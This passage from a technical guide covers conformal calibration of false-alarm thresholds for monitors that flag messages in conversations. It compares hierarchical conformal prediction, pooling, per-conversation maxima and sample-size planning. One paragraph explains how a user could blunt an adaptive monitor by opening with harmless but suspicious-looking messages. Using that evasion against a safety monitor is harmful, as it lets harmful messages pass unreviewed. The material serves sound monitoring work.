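This guarantee applies to a random row from a random new cluster, so it limits the cluster rate. The rows within a cluster can depend on each other in any way, as long as the new row is also chosen at random from its cluster.

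Keeping only one row per cluster makes the threshold less stable. For a large number b of clusters, each with m rows and indicator correlation ρ, the variance of coverage is about p(1 − p)/b with one row per cluster, where p is the target false-alarm rate. Using all the rows multiplies this variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/m. With 200 conversations of 20 messages, a 5% target and an indicator correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate is 1.5 percentage points with one message per conversation and 0.6 with all of them. Discarding 19 of the 20 messages loses nothing only if all messages in a conversation score the same.

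A second random draw from the same data would also give a different threshold. An operator who keeps drawing until the threshold looks convenient loses the guarantee, so it is safer to fix the random seed before looking at the scores.

### Hierarchical conformal prediction

Repeating the draw many times uses more of the data. In each draw, a new score s has the p-value (1 + the number of drawn scores at or above s)/(b + 1). Repeated subsampling averages these p-values and flags the new row if the average is at most alpha. Dunn and colleagues could prove coverage of only 1 − 2 × alpha, because an average of valid p-values is generally valid only after it is doubled. For a 5% target, the proven limit on the false-alarm rate was therefore 10%, although the rate in simulations was close to the target.

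With more and more draws, each row of a cluster appears equally often. Hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), from Lee and colleagues, calculates the limit directly:

1. Give each calibration cluster a weight of 1/(b + 1), divided equally among its rows.
2. Put the remaining weight of 1/(b + 1) at infinity, in place of the unseen new cluster.
3. Use the smallest score at which the weight at or below it reaches 1 − alpha. If no finite score qualifies, the threshold is infinite.

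Suppose an operator has five conversations of unequal length and permits a false-alarm rate of 25%:

| Conversation | Scores | Weight of each message |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1/6 |
| B | 0.12, 0.55 | 1/12 |
| C | 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.70 | 1/24 |
| D | 0.05, 0.10, 0.18, 0.25, 0.40 | 1/30 |
| E | 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 | 1/48 |

The weight above the threshold can be at most 25%, or 12/48. Infinity accounts for 8/48, which leaves 4/48 for real messages. The three highest scores, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75, all come from conversation E and have a combined weight of 3/48. The next score, 0.70, comes from conversation C and has a weight of 2/48. Including it would bring the total for real messages to 5/48, which is over the limit, so the threshold is 0.70.

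Ordinary pooling would set the threshold at the 16th smallest of the 20 scores, 0.65. With one random message per conversation, the threshold would be the highest of the five scores drawn, which could range from 0.35 to 0.90.

The proof that HCP has average coverage of at least 1 − alpha extends the earlier argument for equal clusters:

1. Imagine that the operator can see every row of the new cluster. Give all b + 1 clusters equal weight, divided among their rows, and let t be the smallest score at which the weight at or below it reaches 1 − alpha. Reordering the clusters, or the rows within one, does not change t.
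2. The rows of the new cluster are exchangeable, so the new row scores at or below t with probability equal to the expected share of its cluster that does. The clusters are exchangeable too, so this expected share is the same for all of them and equals the expected total weight at or below t. By the choice of t, that is at least 1 − alpha.
3. HCP replaces the new cluster's scores with infinity. This cannot lower the threshold, so coverage remains at least 1 − alpha.

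If scores from different clusters never tie, average coverage is also at most 1 − alpha + 2/(b + 1). Half of the 2/(b + 1) comes from moving the new cluster's weight to infinity. The other half allows for the jump in total weight at the threshold, which comes from a single cluster. With 50 clusters and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the average rate is between 1.1% and 5%.

Lee and colleagues also show that repeated subsampling is the same as running HCP on a resampled calibration set. Repeated subsampling therefore has coverage of at least 1 − alpha for any number of draws, provided that the cluster sizes are exchangeable too, a condition that the older guarantee of 1 − 2 × alpha does not need. For a monitor with a fixed scoring model, HCP gives the same protection without the random draws.

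HCP is also a case of conformal risk control, which Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conformal Prediction* as a more general framework that can control errors other than missed coverage. Here the loss is the share of a conversation's messages that the monitor flags. HCP picks the lowest threshold at which the sum of these shares over the calibration conversations, plus 1 for the new conversation, is at most alpha × (b + 1). In this form, the method needs only exchangeable conversations, because it limits the average flagged share of a new conversation whatever the order of its messages.

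When all clusters have m rows, HCP, pooled split conformal calibration and Pooling CDFs all pick a score from the same sorted list and differ only in the rank. For the running example of 50 conversations of 20 messages and a 5% target, the average false-alarm rates per message are:

| Design | Rank | If messages are independent | If messages in a conversation are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling CDFs | 950 of 1,000 | 5.1% | 5.9% |
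| Pooled split conformal | 951 of 1,000 | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| HCP | 969 of 1,000 | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| One random message per conversation | 49 of 50 | 3.9% | 3.9% |

HCP sets the rank 18 places higher than ordinary pooling does. This keeps the average within the 5% budget under any dependence. If the messages are nearly independent, the operator leaves almost two percentage points of that budget unused and loses some detection.

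### Giving every message equal weight

HCP controls the cluster rate, not the row rate that determines reviewers' workload. A small change to the pooled rank gives a guarantee for the row rate. Let L be the longest conversation that the product allows. The operator pools all n messages with equal weight and uses the score of rank

ceil((n + L)(1 − alpha)).

This works if conversations are independent draws from one population and the new message is drawn at random from future traffic. A conversation with 50 messages is then 25 times as likely to supply that message as a conversation with two. If we pool the new conversation with the b calibration conversations and ignore which one is new, the new message is equally likely to be any message in the pool, so the usual rank argument applies. The operator cannot see the rest of the new conversation, but it has at most L messages, and giving all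 L an infinite score can only raise the threshold.

In the earlier mix of 800 short and 200 long conversations, n is 11,600 and L is 50. For a 5% target the rank is 11,068, compared with 11,021 for ordinary pooling, so 532 calibration messages lie above the threshold instead of 579.

The correction makes the threshold more conservative when one conversation can be long relative to the whole calibration set. With only 1,000 messages and the same maximum length, the rank is 998, because the unseen conversation alone could account for nearly 5% of the combined messages. If all clusters have exactly L rows, the rank is the same as in HCP.

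### Pooling CDFs and Double Conformal

Pooling CDFs is HCP without the weight at infinity. It gives a finite threshold even with one cluster, but it can have the average shortfall described earlier. Lee and colleagues derive the limit on that shortfall by showing that the method is equivalent to HCP with a permitted rate of alpha + (1 − alpha)/(b + 1). The two methods converge as clusters are added, and with several hundred clusters they differ little.

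Double Conformal splits the permitted rate, alpha, in half. It computes an ordinary conformal threshold within each cluster at rate alpha/2, then treats these b thresholds as scores and applies the conformal rank to them, again at rate alpha/2. The final threshold is below the new cluster's own threshold with probability at most alpha/2, and the new row exceeds its cluster's threshold with probability at most alpha/2. The new row therefore exceeds the final threshold with probability at most alpha.

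This sum doesn't account for overlap between the two kinds of failure, so the method is usually far too conservative. It also requires clusters of equal size, which the operator can arrange by discarding rows. A 5% target requires at least 39 conversations with at least 39 messages each.

The earlier simulation figures for Pooling CDFs come from 500 trials in which Lee and colleagues compared four methods with an 80% target. Of the 20 groups in one setting and the 100 in the other, half served to fit a linear regression and half to calibrate. The standard deviations below come from multiplying the published standard errors by √500. They describe how much coverage varied from trial to trial:

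| Method | Coverage, 10 groups of two | Standard deviation | Interval width | Coverage, 50 groups of five | Standard deviation | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5% | 7.6 points | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.1 points | 3.84 |
| Pooling CDFs | 76.6% | 9.4 points | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.4 points | 3.69 |
| Double Conformal | 89.4% | 6.9 points | 5.75 | 96.3% | 1.3 points | 6.34 |
| One random row per group | 81.8% | 10.7 points | 4.82 | 80.5% | 5.6 points | 3.85 |

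With 50 calibration groups, HCP and the single-row design produce intervals of almost the same average width, but coverage varies nearly twice as much with the single-row design. An operator who will fit only one threshold therefore has good reason to prefer HCP. With ten groups the choice is less clear, because HCP overshoots the target coverage by more than five percentage points. Most of the excess comes from rounding and the weight at infinity, which lead HCP to use the 18th of 20 scores. That score would cover 85.7% of new rows even if all rows were independent.

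The simulation did not include ordinary pooled split conformal calibration, which most operators would otherwise use. The trials therefore compare the repairs with each other but don't measure how much any of them improves on that method. With independent rows, pooled calibration would cover 81.0% and 80.1% in the two settings.

Under the published definition of Double Conformal, a group needs at least nine rows for a finite threshold at this target, so groups of two or five rows should give infinite intervals. The table's finite widths for these groups must come from some other rule.

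Dunn and colleagues earlier tested the methods with 100 rows per group and a 90% target. Double Conformal covered nearly everything, but its intervals averaged about 8 in length even with 200 or more groups, when a length of 4.65 would have been enough. Pooling CDFs covered less than the target with up to about 35 groups. In a second test, one group had 1,000 rows, the others had five each, and almost all of the variation was between groups. Pooling CDFs gives the large group no more weight than the others, so its coverage was only about five percentage points below the target once there were at least 20 groups.

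### One score per conversation

All of these designs control a rate per message. An operator who wants to limit the share of benign conversations with any false alarm can take the highest score in each calibration conversation and apply split conformal calibration to these b maxima. A new benign conversation contains a false alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, which happens with probability at most alpha.

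The proof uses only the first condition of hierarchical exchangeability, so the turns need not be exchangeable. *Conformal causal inference for cluster randomized trials* (Wang, Li and Yu, 2024) makes the same distinction in medical statistics. Its prediction intervals for the average outcome of a whole cluster, such as a hospital, require no assumption about how patients within it are related, but its intervals for one patient require the patients in a cluster to be exchangeable.

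The monitors of Schirmer and colleagues and of Gao, and those for robot policies, already work this way, as described earlier.

Other summaries give other guarantees:

- The second-highest score limits the share of conversations with two or more false alarms.
- The score below which 95% of a conversation's messages fall limits the share of conversations in which the monitor flags more than 5% of the messages.
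- For a filter that removes unsupported sentences from a generated answer, the summary can be the highest confidence score among the answer's false sentences. Keeping only sentences above the threshold then limits the share of answers that retain any false sentence.

The second of these concerns a whole set of new rows at once. In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) study two types of coverage for data from several environments. Mallick and colleagues describe that work as mainly about such sets.

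Summarizing each conversation by its maximum score raises the threshold. In the example with five conversations, the maxima are 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.90. At a permitted rate of 25%, the threshold is 0.90, compared with 0.70 under HCP. A higher threshold lets more harmful messages through, as in Raghav's comparison of per-call and per-episode thresholds.

### Ordered turns

The turns of a conversation come in a fixed order, and the twentieth is rarely interchangeable with the first. This violates the second condition of hierarchical exchangeability. An operator can restore this condition artificially by shuffling the turns within each calibration conversation, but the guarantee then applies only to a randomly chosen turn of a new conversation, and not specifically to the first, last or worst turn.

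The false-alarm rates per turn and per conversation can differ widely. Suppose every conversation has 20 turns, and last turns always score higher than earlier turns from any conversation because the monitor rereads the whole transcript each time. With 50 calibration conversations and a 5% target, HCP sets the threshold at the 969th smallest of the 1,000 scores. The lowest 950 all come from earlier turns, so the threshold is the 19th smallest of the 50 last-turn scores. A new conversation's last turn exceeds it with probability 32/51, or 63%. The guarantee still holds because the false-alarm rate averaged over all 20 turns is 3.1%, below the 5% target.

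More calibration data makes this worse. With 1,000 calibration conversations, HCP's overall flag rate gets closer to the 5% limit, which is exactly one turn in 20, and it flags 98% of last turns.

An operator who cares about a particular turn should calibrate on that turn alone. For the tenth turn, this means taking the tenth score from every calibration conversation that lasted that long. If a new conversation also reaches turn ten, its tenth score is exchangeable with those scores, and the rank proof applies. The same method works for last turns if the monitor's alarms do not affect when a conversation ends. Each threshold uses only one score per conversation, so late turns, which fewer conversations reach, may have too few scores.

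Calibrating on each conversation's maximum score avoids having to choose a turn. If at most 5% of benign conversations contain any alarm, then at most 5% have an alarm at whichever turn the operator picks, whether that is the last turn or one chosen by another rule.

### Conversations already under way

HCP assumes that the new cluster is completely unseen, so it makes no use of turns that the monitor has already scored in the current conversation. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* borrows a length for the unfinished cluster. Mallick and colleagues suppose that o rows are available from the current cluster and proceed as follows:

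1. Select the calibration clusters with more than o rows.
2. Choose one of them at random as a donor, and treat the current cluster as if it had the donor's size.
3. Remove the donor from the calibration set, so that its size does not appear twice.
4. Give the current cluster and each remaining selected cluster equal weight, divided among their rows. The current cluster's seen rows keep their share, and the share of its unseen rows goes to infinity.
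5. Set the threshold as in HCP.

Suppose 20 calibration conversations have 21 messages each, and the current conversation has had ten. HCP puts 1/21 of the total weight at infinity, or 4.8%. The new method puts 11/21 as much weight there as it gives each calibration conversation, which is 2.6% of the total. The threshold can therefore be lower for the same target.

The method can also use some of the seen rows to adapt the score to the current cluster. Mallick and colleagues use the first half of these rows to estimate the cluster's typical outcome, and do the same in every calibration cluster. Donors close to o in size work best, because a much larger donor would put more weight at infinity. The experiments therefore choose donors from at most half of the clusters and train the model on the others.

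Average coverage is at least 1 − alpha if the two earlier assumptions, on cluster sizes and independent rows, hold and the clusters' underlying distributions are exchangeable.

In simulations with 20 reference groups of 21 rows and a 90% target, the average prediction interval width fell from 34.2 with no rows seen to 13.6 with 20 rows seen. Coverage fell from 92.4% to 89.3%, which is within one standard error of the target. Without adapting the score to the group, the width fell only to 26.7, so most of the gain came from better predictions rather than the borrowed size. At a 95% target, HCP gave infinite intervals because it had only ten calibration groups, while the new method gave finite ones with 15 and 20 rows seen.

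A test on US census data involved predicting the incomes of immigrants in 212 areas of California. Each of 1,000 trials used 20 reference areas and a target coverage of 90%. HCP's intervals averaged about $531,000 wide and covered 98.3% of incomes. Given data on 20 people from the new area, the new method produced intervals that averaged about $175,000 wide and covered 93.8%.

Census records have no meaningful order, and Mallick and colleagues shuffled the people within each area before the test. A live monitor cannot shuffle turns, because it receives the early ones first. If scores tend to rise during a conversation, the first ten turns are a poor guide to the eleventh, and the assumption of independent draws fails. Conversation length may also be related to the scores. In the paper's sensitivity experiments, moderate violations of the size assumption did not necessarily have a large effect,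 but the proof no longer applies.

Adapting a monitor's score to each conversation carries another risk. A user could raise the conversation's baseline by opening with harmless messages that look suspicious, which would make a later harmful message stand out less. The guarantee doesn't protect against this because it only limits false alarms.

### Samples with known selection probabilities

An operator may also calibrate on a deliberately uneven sample of a log, for example by including more messages from a small but important product. Wieczorek treats this as a survey problem. The log is a fixed population, and the guarantee applies to a message chosen uniformly at random from it. The only randomness comes from the sampling, whose probabilities the operator knows.

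If the operator draws messages independently and with replacement, each sampled message gets a weight of one divided by its selection probability. The new message's weight is assigned to a score of infinity. In Wieczorek's example, the sampled scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the new item would have had weight 3. Scores up to 3 account for 9 of the total weight of 13, or 69%, so a 75% target gives a threshold of 4. Without the weight at infinity, the threshold would have been 3.

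This threshold depends on the weight of the message under review. A monitor can apply a single threshold to all traffic by using the largest possible weight, but that threshold will be somewhat more conservative.

No exact proof covers samples drawn without replacement, though they behave similarly when the sample is a small part of the population. For stratified samples, Wieczorek recommends a separate threshold in each stratum, which also guarantees coverage within each stratum. For clustered samples, Wieczorek uses one random row per cluster, provided that every cluster was equally likely to enter the sample, and leaves unequal selection probabilities to further research.

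Wieczorek tested the clustered design in a simulation with 6,153 California schools. Each of 1,000 samples contained every school in 24 randomly chosen districts, or about 200 schools. At an 80% target, the 95% confidence interval for average coverage was 79.1% to 81.1% with ordinary pooled calibration and 79.9% to 81.7% with one random school per district. Wieczorek concludes that ignoring the clusters led to undercoverage, but the pooled interval includes 80%, so the simulation shows no clear loss of coverage at this target.

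The design and the simulation also weight schools differently. Sampling one random school per district supports a guarantee for a random school from a random district, but the simulation measured coverage with all schools weighted equally. This gives large districts more weight in the simulation's coverage rate, and districts in the data vary greatly in size.

Real surveys combine stratification, clustering and unequal probabilities. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) calls it theoretically intractable to account for every feature of such a design. It works with simplified designs, including sampling within selected clusters, and advises analysts to choose the one closest to the real design. Some labels may also be missing, for instance when reviewers have checked only some of a conversation's messages. For this case, Yi and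 Wang's R package *Hierarchical Conformal Prediction for Clustered Data with Missing Responses* combines repeated subsampling within clusters with weights that correct for the missing labels.

An operator who needs a guarantee only for the rest of the same log can avoid most of these difficulties by drawing single messages at random, as described earlier.

### Choosing a design

The choice depends mainly on which rate the operator has promised to control:

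| Rate to control | Design | Main assumptions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags for a random message from a random new conversation | HCP | Exchangeable conversations | Cautious when there are few conversations |
| The same rate, with the simplest procedure | One random message per conversation | Exchangeable conversations | Threshold varies more between calibrations |
| Share of all benign messages flagged | Pooled scores with rank ceil((n + L)(1 − alpha)) | Independent conversations with a known maximum length | Very cautious if one conversation can be long relative to the data |
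| Share of benign conversations with any alarm | Highest score per conversation | Exchangeable conversations | High threshold and lower detection |
| Flags at one particular turn | That turn's score from each conversation | Exchangeable conversations among those that reach the turn | A separate threshold for each turn |
| Flags for the next row of a partly seen cluster | Generalized HCP | Independent rows within a cluster, and sizes unrelated to scores | Assumptions that conversations often violate |
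| Share of messages flagged in a log sampled unevenly | Weighted conformal calibration | Independent draws with known selection probabilities | No general method for clusters with unequal probabilities |

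## How many conversations or documents to collect

The number of conversations limits how low a false-alarm target an operator can set, and longer conversations don't relax that limit. Once the operator has enough conversations, they can choose how to divide the remaining labelling budget between new conversations and more messages from each. The calculations below assume that conversations are independent. If the independent units are users or prompt templates instead, the same calculations apply to those units.

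### The minimum for a finite threshold

With one score per conversation, the conformal rank is ceil((b + 1)(1 − alpha)). The threshold is finite only if this rank is at most b, which requires

b ≥ 1/alpha − 1.

A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 conversations and a 0.1% target needs at least 999, however many messages each conversation contains. HCP has the same minimum, because the weight of 1/(b + 1) that it puts at infinity cannot exceed alpha. The pooled design with rank ceil((n + L)(1 − alpha)) needs at least L(1/alpha − 1) messages, where L is the maximum conversation length. For a 1% target and a maximum of 50 messages per conversation, that is 4,950 messages, or 99 full-length conversations.

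Ordinary pooling produces a finite threshold with far fewer conversations, but its average false-alarm rate can be far above a 1% target, as in the earlier example of five documents. To be sure that clustering adds no more than a tenth of the target to the average rate, an operator who pools needs (1 − alpha)/(b + 1) ≤ alpha/10. For a 1% target, this requires at least 989 conversations.

Collecting only the minimum also leaves a large risk that the one threshold the operator fits will give too many false alarms. With 99 conversations and one message from each, the threshold is the highest score, and the false-alarm rate averages exactly 1% across calibrations if there are no ties. But the rate exceeds 1% in 37% of calibrations, 2% in 14% and 3% in 5%.

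### What longer conversations add

Extra messages from the same conversation make the threshold more stable, but each one adds less than the last. For equal clusters with indicator correlation ρ, the effective sample size, bm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], approaches b/ρ as m grows. Noonan's two measured correlations near the 90% level show how much the ceiling can vary. The value was 0.037 for sentences from the same news document and 0.495 for partial solutions to the same mathematics question:

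| Rows per cluster | Effective rows per cluster, ρ = 0.037 | Effective rows per cluster, ρ = 0.495 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 11.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 27.0 | 2.0 |

At the higher correlation, a conversation of any length gives about as much information as two independent messages. For a 1% target, the relevant correlation is the one at the 99% level, which may differ from both of these values.

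Noonan warns that the ceiling is not a theorem. The variance result assumes that m stays fixed as the number of clusters grows, so it does not cover a few very long conversations. With five conversations, the count of rows below the cutoff is a sum of only five independent terms, so a normal approximation may be poor however long the conversations are. The correlation can also change with length, for example if a conversation settles into one topic.

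### The best number of messages per conversation

Suppose a new conversation costs C and each message labelled in it costs c. C might cover finding the conversation, removing personal data and reading enough to understand it. A budget B then pays for b = B/(C + cm) conversations. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

variance ≈ alpha(1 − alpha)/B × [C(1 − ρ)/m + cρm + Cρ + c(1 − ρ)].

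Only the first two terms in brackets depend on m. The first falls as m increases, because each conversation's fixed cost is spread over more messages. The second rises, because the messages repeat more of the same information. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

m* = √[C(1 − ρ)/(cρ)].

If a new conversation costs 20 times as much as another message, the best number of messages per conversation is about 23 at a correlation of 0.037 and between 4 and 5 at 0.495.

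Candel and van Breukelen (2026), in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, derive the same expression for the size of therapy groups in medical trials. Their ρ is the correlation between continuous outcomes rather than indicators.

Hitting the exact optimum rarely matters much. In a planning example from *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, each subject costs 60 and each sample costs 10. The formula gives an optimum of 3.74 samples per subject. The whole study costs 8,640 with three samples per subject, 8,400 with four and 8,580 with five, but 12,180 with one.

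The operator won't know the correlation before collecting data. Candel and van Breukelen recommend a maximin design, which gives the best precision under the least favourable plausible values. For positively correlated messages, that means planning for the highest plausible correlation. If the plausible range runs from 0.037 to 0.495 and the cost ratio is 20, the operator would label five messages per conversation. If the true correlation were 0.037, the variance would be 69% higher than with 23 messages per conversation, but still less than half the variance the operator had planned for.

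Candel and van Breukelen acknowledge that this approach can require a large budget to guard against an unlikely value. The operator could instead stay close to the optimum across the whole range. Eleven messages per conversation would keep the variance within 14% of the optimum at both correlations, but the operator could no longer count on the precision planned for the worst case.

An operator who takes the same number of messages from every conversation gives conversations equal weight, so a pooled threshold targets the cluster rate. To target the row rate, the operator has to weight each sampled message in proportion to the length of its conversation. The operator should also choose the messages at random, because the first five turns may score differently from later ones.

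### Thresholds that hold with stated confidence

An operator may want 95% confidence that the threshold from a single calibration keeps false alarms within the target. With one random message from each of b independent conversations, the binomial distribution gives an exact rule. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, states it for a threshold that leaves r of the calibration scores above it:

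1. Let the true cutoff be the score that a share alpha of benign traffic exceeds. The fitted threshold has a false-alarm rate above alpha when it lies below this cutoff.
2. For continuous scores, that happens exactly when at most r calibration scores lie above the true cutoff.
3. Each score lies above it with probability alpha, independently of the others. The probability of a bad threshold is therefore the probability that a binomial count with b trials and success probability alpha is at most r.

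If the threshold is the highest score, r = 0 and the probability of a bad threshold is (1 − alpha)ᵇ. To keep that probability below 5%, the operator needs at least 299 conversations for a 1% target (0.99²⁹⁸ is just above 5% and 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below) and 2,995 for a 0.1% target. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) gives the same limit as the lowest target that a calibration set of a given size can support.

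At 299 conversations, the threshold is usually much stricter than necessary. More conversations let the operator leave more scores above it:

| Scores above the threshold | Conversations needed | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.33% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.42% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.65% |

In all four rows, the false-alarm rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. With 299 conversations, the average false-alarm rate is only a third of that limit. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) treats a calibration set as large enough when the upper confidence bound is within 10% of the true error rate. Its simulations at 90% confidence suggest that this takes about 1,000 independent examples for a 10% error rate, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%.

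Zwart turns the binomial rule into an algorithm that picks the least strict rank that meets the coverage target with the required confidence. A version for short periods also accounts for chance variation in the future cases. Zwart tested this version on a million simulated calibrations, with a target of 90% coverage over the next 100 cases, to be met with 90% confidence. With 50 calibration examples, the ordinary conformal rank missed the target 40% of the time and the corrected rank 5%. With 500 examples, the figures were 42% and 9%, so the larger calibration set did not bring the ordinary rank's misses within the allowed 10%. Zwart derives the underlying Beta law from exchangeability alone, but the law also requires independence, as explained earlier.

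### Pooled messages with any dependence

The binomial rule uses one message per conversation. For an operator who wants to pool all of them, Noonan proves a bound that permits any dependence within clusters. For equal clusters and 95% confidence, it works as follows:

1. Raise the rank to k = ceil((n + 1)(1 − alpha + ε)), where ε is a safety margin.
2. The fitted threshold has too many false alarms only if at least k calibration rows lie at or below the true cutoff. The expected number is n(1 − alpha), so this requires a surplus of at least nε rows.
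3. Each cluster contributes between 0 and m rows to the count, and clusters are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, a surplus that large has probability at most exp(−2bε²).
4. Setting this probability to 5% gives ε = √(ln 20/(2b)).

The rank must not exceed n, so ε must be slightly smaller than alpha. This requires the number of clusters, b, to be slightly more than ln 20/(2 × alpha²), or about 15,000 for a 1% target. Clusters of unequal size need a larger margin because n²/Σmⱼ² replaces b. By this measure, the 946 CoNLL-2003 documents are equivalent to 532 documents of equal size.

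| False-alarm target | Finite threshold, one row per cluster | 95% confidence, one row per cluster | 95% confidence, Noonan's pooled bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | about 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

Allowing any dependence within conversations does not explain the gap between 299 and 15,000. Suppose the operator pools all messages from conversations of equal length and uses the highest score as the threshold. This threshold is too low only if no calibration message exceeds the true cutoff. On average, a share alpha of a conversation's messages exceed it, so the probability that a conversation contains at least one such message is at least alpha. The probability that none of the b conversations contains one is therefore at most (1 − alpha)ᵇ, and 299 conversations are enough for a 1% target under any such dependence.

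The gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that each conversation's flagged share lies between 0 and 1. Such a share can have a variance as large as 1/4, but if its mean is 1%, the variance cannot exceed 0.01 × 0.99, about 25 times smaller. Ignoring the mean multiplies the required number of conversations by roughly 1/(2 × alpha), which is 50 at 1% and 500 at 0.1%.

The same kind of loss occurs with independent data. Zwart also tried a worst-case correction with a similar square-root margin. With 100 independent examples, a 10% target and 90% confidence, the margin exceeded the target, so the correction could not certify a threshold. The binomial method could certify one under the same conditions, using the sixth-highest score as the threshold.

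Bates and colleagues give a tighter version of Hoeffding's inequality that does take the mean into account. If the true average flagged share is alpha, the average over b calibration conversations is t or less, for t below alpha, with probability at most

exp(−b × [t ln(t/alpha) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − alpha))]).

At t = 0 this reduces to (1 − alpha)ᵇ, which again gives 299 conversations. An operator can also fix a positive t in advance and use the lowest threshold at which the average flagged share in the calibration set is at most t. With t = 0.5% and a 1% target, the tighter inequality requires 1,937 conversations and the simple one requires 59,915.

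The highest pooled score is a very strict threshold because, with 299 conversations of 20 messages each, it is the highest of 5,980 scores. If the messages were independent, the false-alarm rate would average 0.02%, compared with 0.33% when the operator draws one message per conversation. For losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of a conversation's messages that are flagged, Bates and colleagues recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. This bound adapts to the observed variance, so it can give a less strict threshold when the shares vary little between conversations.

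### Why an effective sample size gives no guarantee

An operator cannot reliably avoid these strict thresholds by estimating the effective sample size and putting it into the binomial rule. An effective sample size only describes a variance, and the estimate can fail in exactly those calibrations where the threshold is too low.

Suppose 1% of benign conversations quote malware, and every message in them scores higher than any message in the other conversations, where messages score independently. The operator collects 100 conversations of 20 messages each and sets a 1% target. The probability that none of these conversations quotes malware is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case, the messages look independent, and the estimated effective sample size is close to 2,000.

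For 2,000 independent messages, the binomial rule allows 12 scores above the threshold. But in these calibrations even the highest score lies below the true cutoff. The monitor flags every message in the malware conversations and about 0.65% of the rest, so its false-alarm rate averages 1.6%. The operator expected at most a 5% chance that this rate would exceed 1%, but the chance is at least 37%.

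This example also shows that 299 conversations is the minimum. With 298, the sample misses the malware conversations slightly more than 5% of the time, and then no score in the calibration set is high enough. An operator can guarantee 95% confidence with fewer conversations only by assuming something about the dependence within each conversation.

In simulations by Bates and colleagues, normal approximations based on the central limit theorem also gave upper bounds that sometimes fell short of their stated confidence, especially when the true error rate was low. The effective sample size is still useful for comparing collection plans, as long as another calculation provides the guarantee.

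### A plan for a fixed labelling budget

Suppose the operator has 12,000 units to spend, with a cost of 20 units for each new conversation and 1 unit for each labelled message. The target is a 1% false-alarm rate for a random message from a random conversation. The conversations are long enough for the operator to draw up to 100 random messages from each. The table compares four ways to spend the budget, using the two measured correlations as low and high guesses:

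| Messages per conversation | Conversations | Messages labelled | Effective size, ρ = 0.037 | Effective size, ρ = 0.495 | Messages above the HCP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2,145 | 200 | 1 |
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 3,523 | 577 | 40 |
| 5 | 480 | 2,400 | 2,091 | 805 | 19 |
| 1 | 571 | 571 | 571 | 571 | 4 |

Labelling 100 messages per conversation yields by far the most data but leaves the operator with only one conversation more than the minimum. HCP then reserves almost the whole 1% for the unseen conversation, and the threshold is the second-highest of 10,000 scores. If messages were nearly independent, the monitor would flag about 0.02% of benign traffic and miss harmful messages that a threshold that flagged 1% would catch. The operator cannot promise anything at 95% confidence without assumptions about the dependence between messages.

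The choice between 20 and five messages depends on the correlation. If the correlation is low, the variance formula for a pooled threshold gives the false-alarm rate a standard deviation of about 0.17 percentage points with 20 messages and 0.22 with five. If the correlation is high, the figures are 0.41 and 0.35. Five messages is the safer choice for an operator with no pilot data, because it adds only about 0.05 points to the standard deviation if the correlation turns out to be low.

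The operator may also want 95% confidence that the fitted threshold meets the false-alarm target. With one random message from each conversation, 300 conversations allow only the highest score as the threshold, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 0.33%. With 480 conversations, the operator can use the second-highest score, and the average rate is 0.42%. Using the third-highest would take 628 conversations, but the budget covers only 571, even at one message each.

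A limit on the share of conversations with any false alarm would change the plan, because the operator can't find a conversation's highest score from a sample of its messages. If each conversation has 100 messages and a person has to check them all, one conversation uses 120 units. The 299 conversations needed for a 1% limit with 95% confidence would then use 35,880 units, three times the budget.

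The budget is also too small for a 0.1% target. Even with one message per conversation, a finite threshold requires 999 conversations, which would use 20,979 units, and 95% confidence requires 2,995, which would use 62,895.

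## Checking a calibrated threshold

A published threshold usually comes with a target coverage, a measured coverage and the numbers of calibration and test rows. Readers cannot tell from these figures alone whether the developer handled clustering correctly. They also need to know how the developer split the clusters between calibration and test sets, and how much the result depends on that split.

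### Random re-splitting

One popular check is misleading. The developer pools the calibration and test scores, splits them at random many times, recalculates coverage for each split, and takes an average close to the target as a sign that the threshold is valid. As with the shuffled corpus described earlier, random assignment makes the rows exchangeable, so average coverage meets the target by construction.

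Suppose a developer has 75 conversations, each with 20 nearly identical messages. The developer calibrates on two-thirds of the data with a 95% target and tests on the rest. Counting ranks gives these results for the two ways of splitting:

| What the developer assigns at random | Average coverage | Standard deviation across splits | Splits with a measured false-alarm rate of 12% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
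| Single messages | 95.0% | 1.2 points | Practically none |
| Whole conversations | 94.1% | 5.7 points | 20% |

When the developer assigns messages individually to the calibration and test sets, almost every test message has near-copies in the calibration set. Messages from a new conversation have none, so only the second row describes what would happen with new users.

Kotte used random re-splitting to check PASC, the pipeline calibration method whose score Noonan borrowed for the CoNLL-2003 experiment. Kotte pooled 1,000 calibration scores and 500 test scores from the stage that finds names in text, then re-split them 200 times:

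| Target coverage | Coverage on the original test set | Average after re-splitting | Standard deviation of re-splits | Original result below average by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
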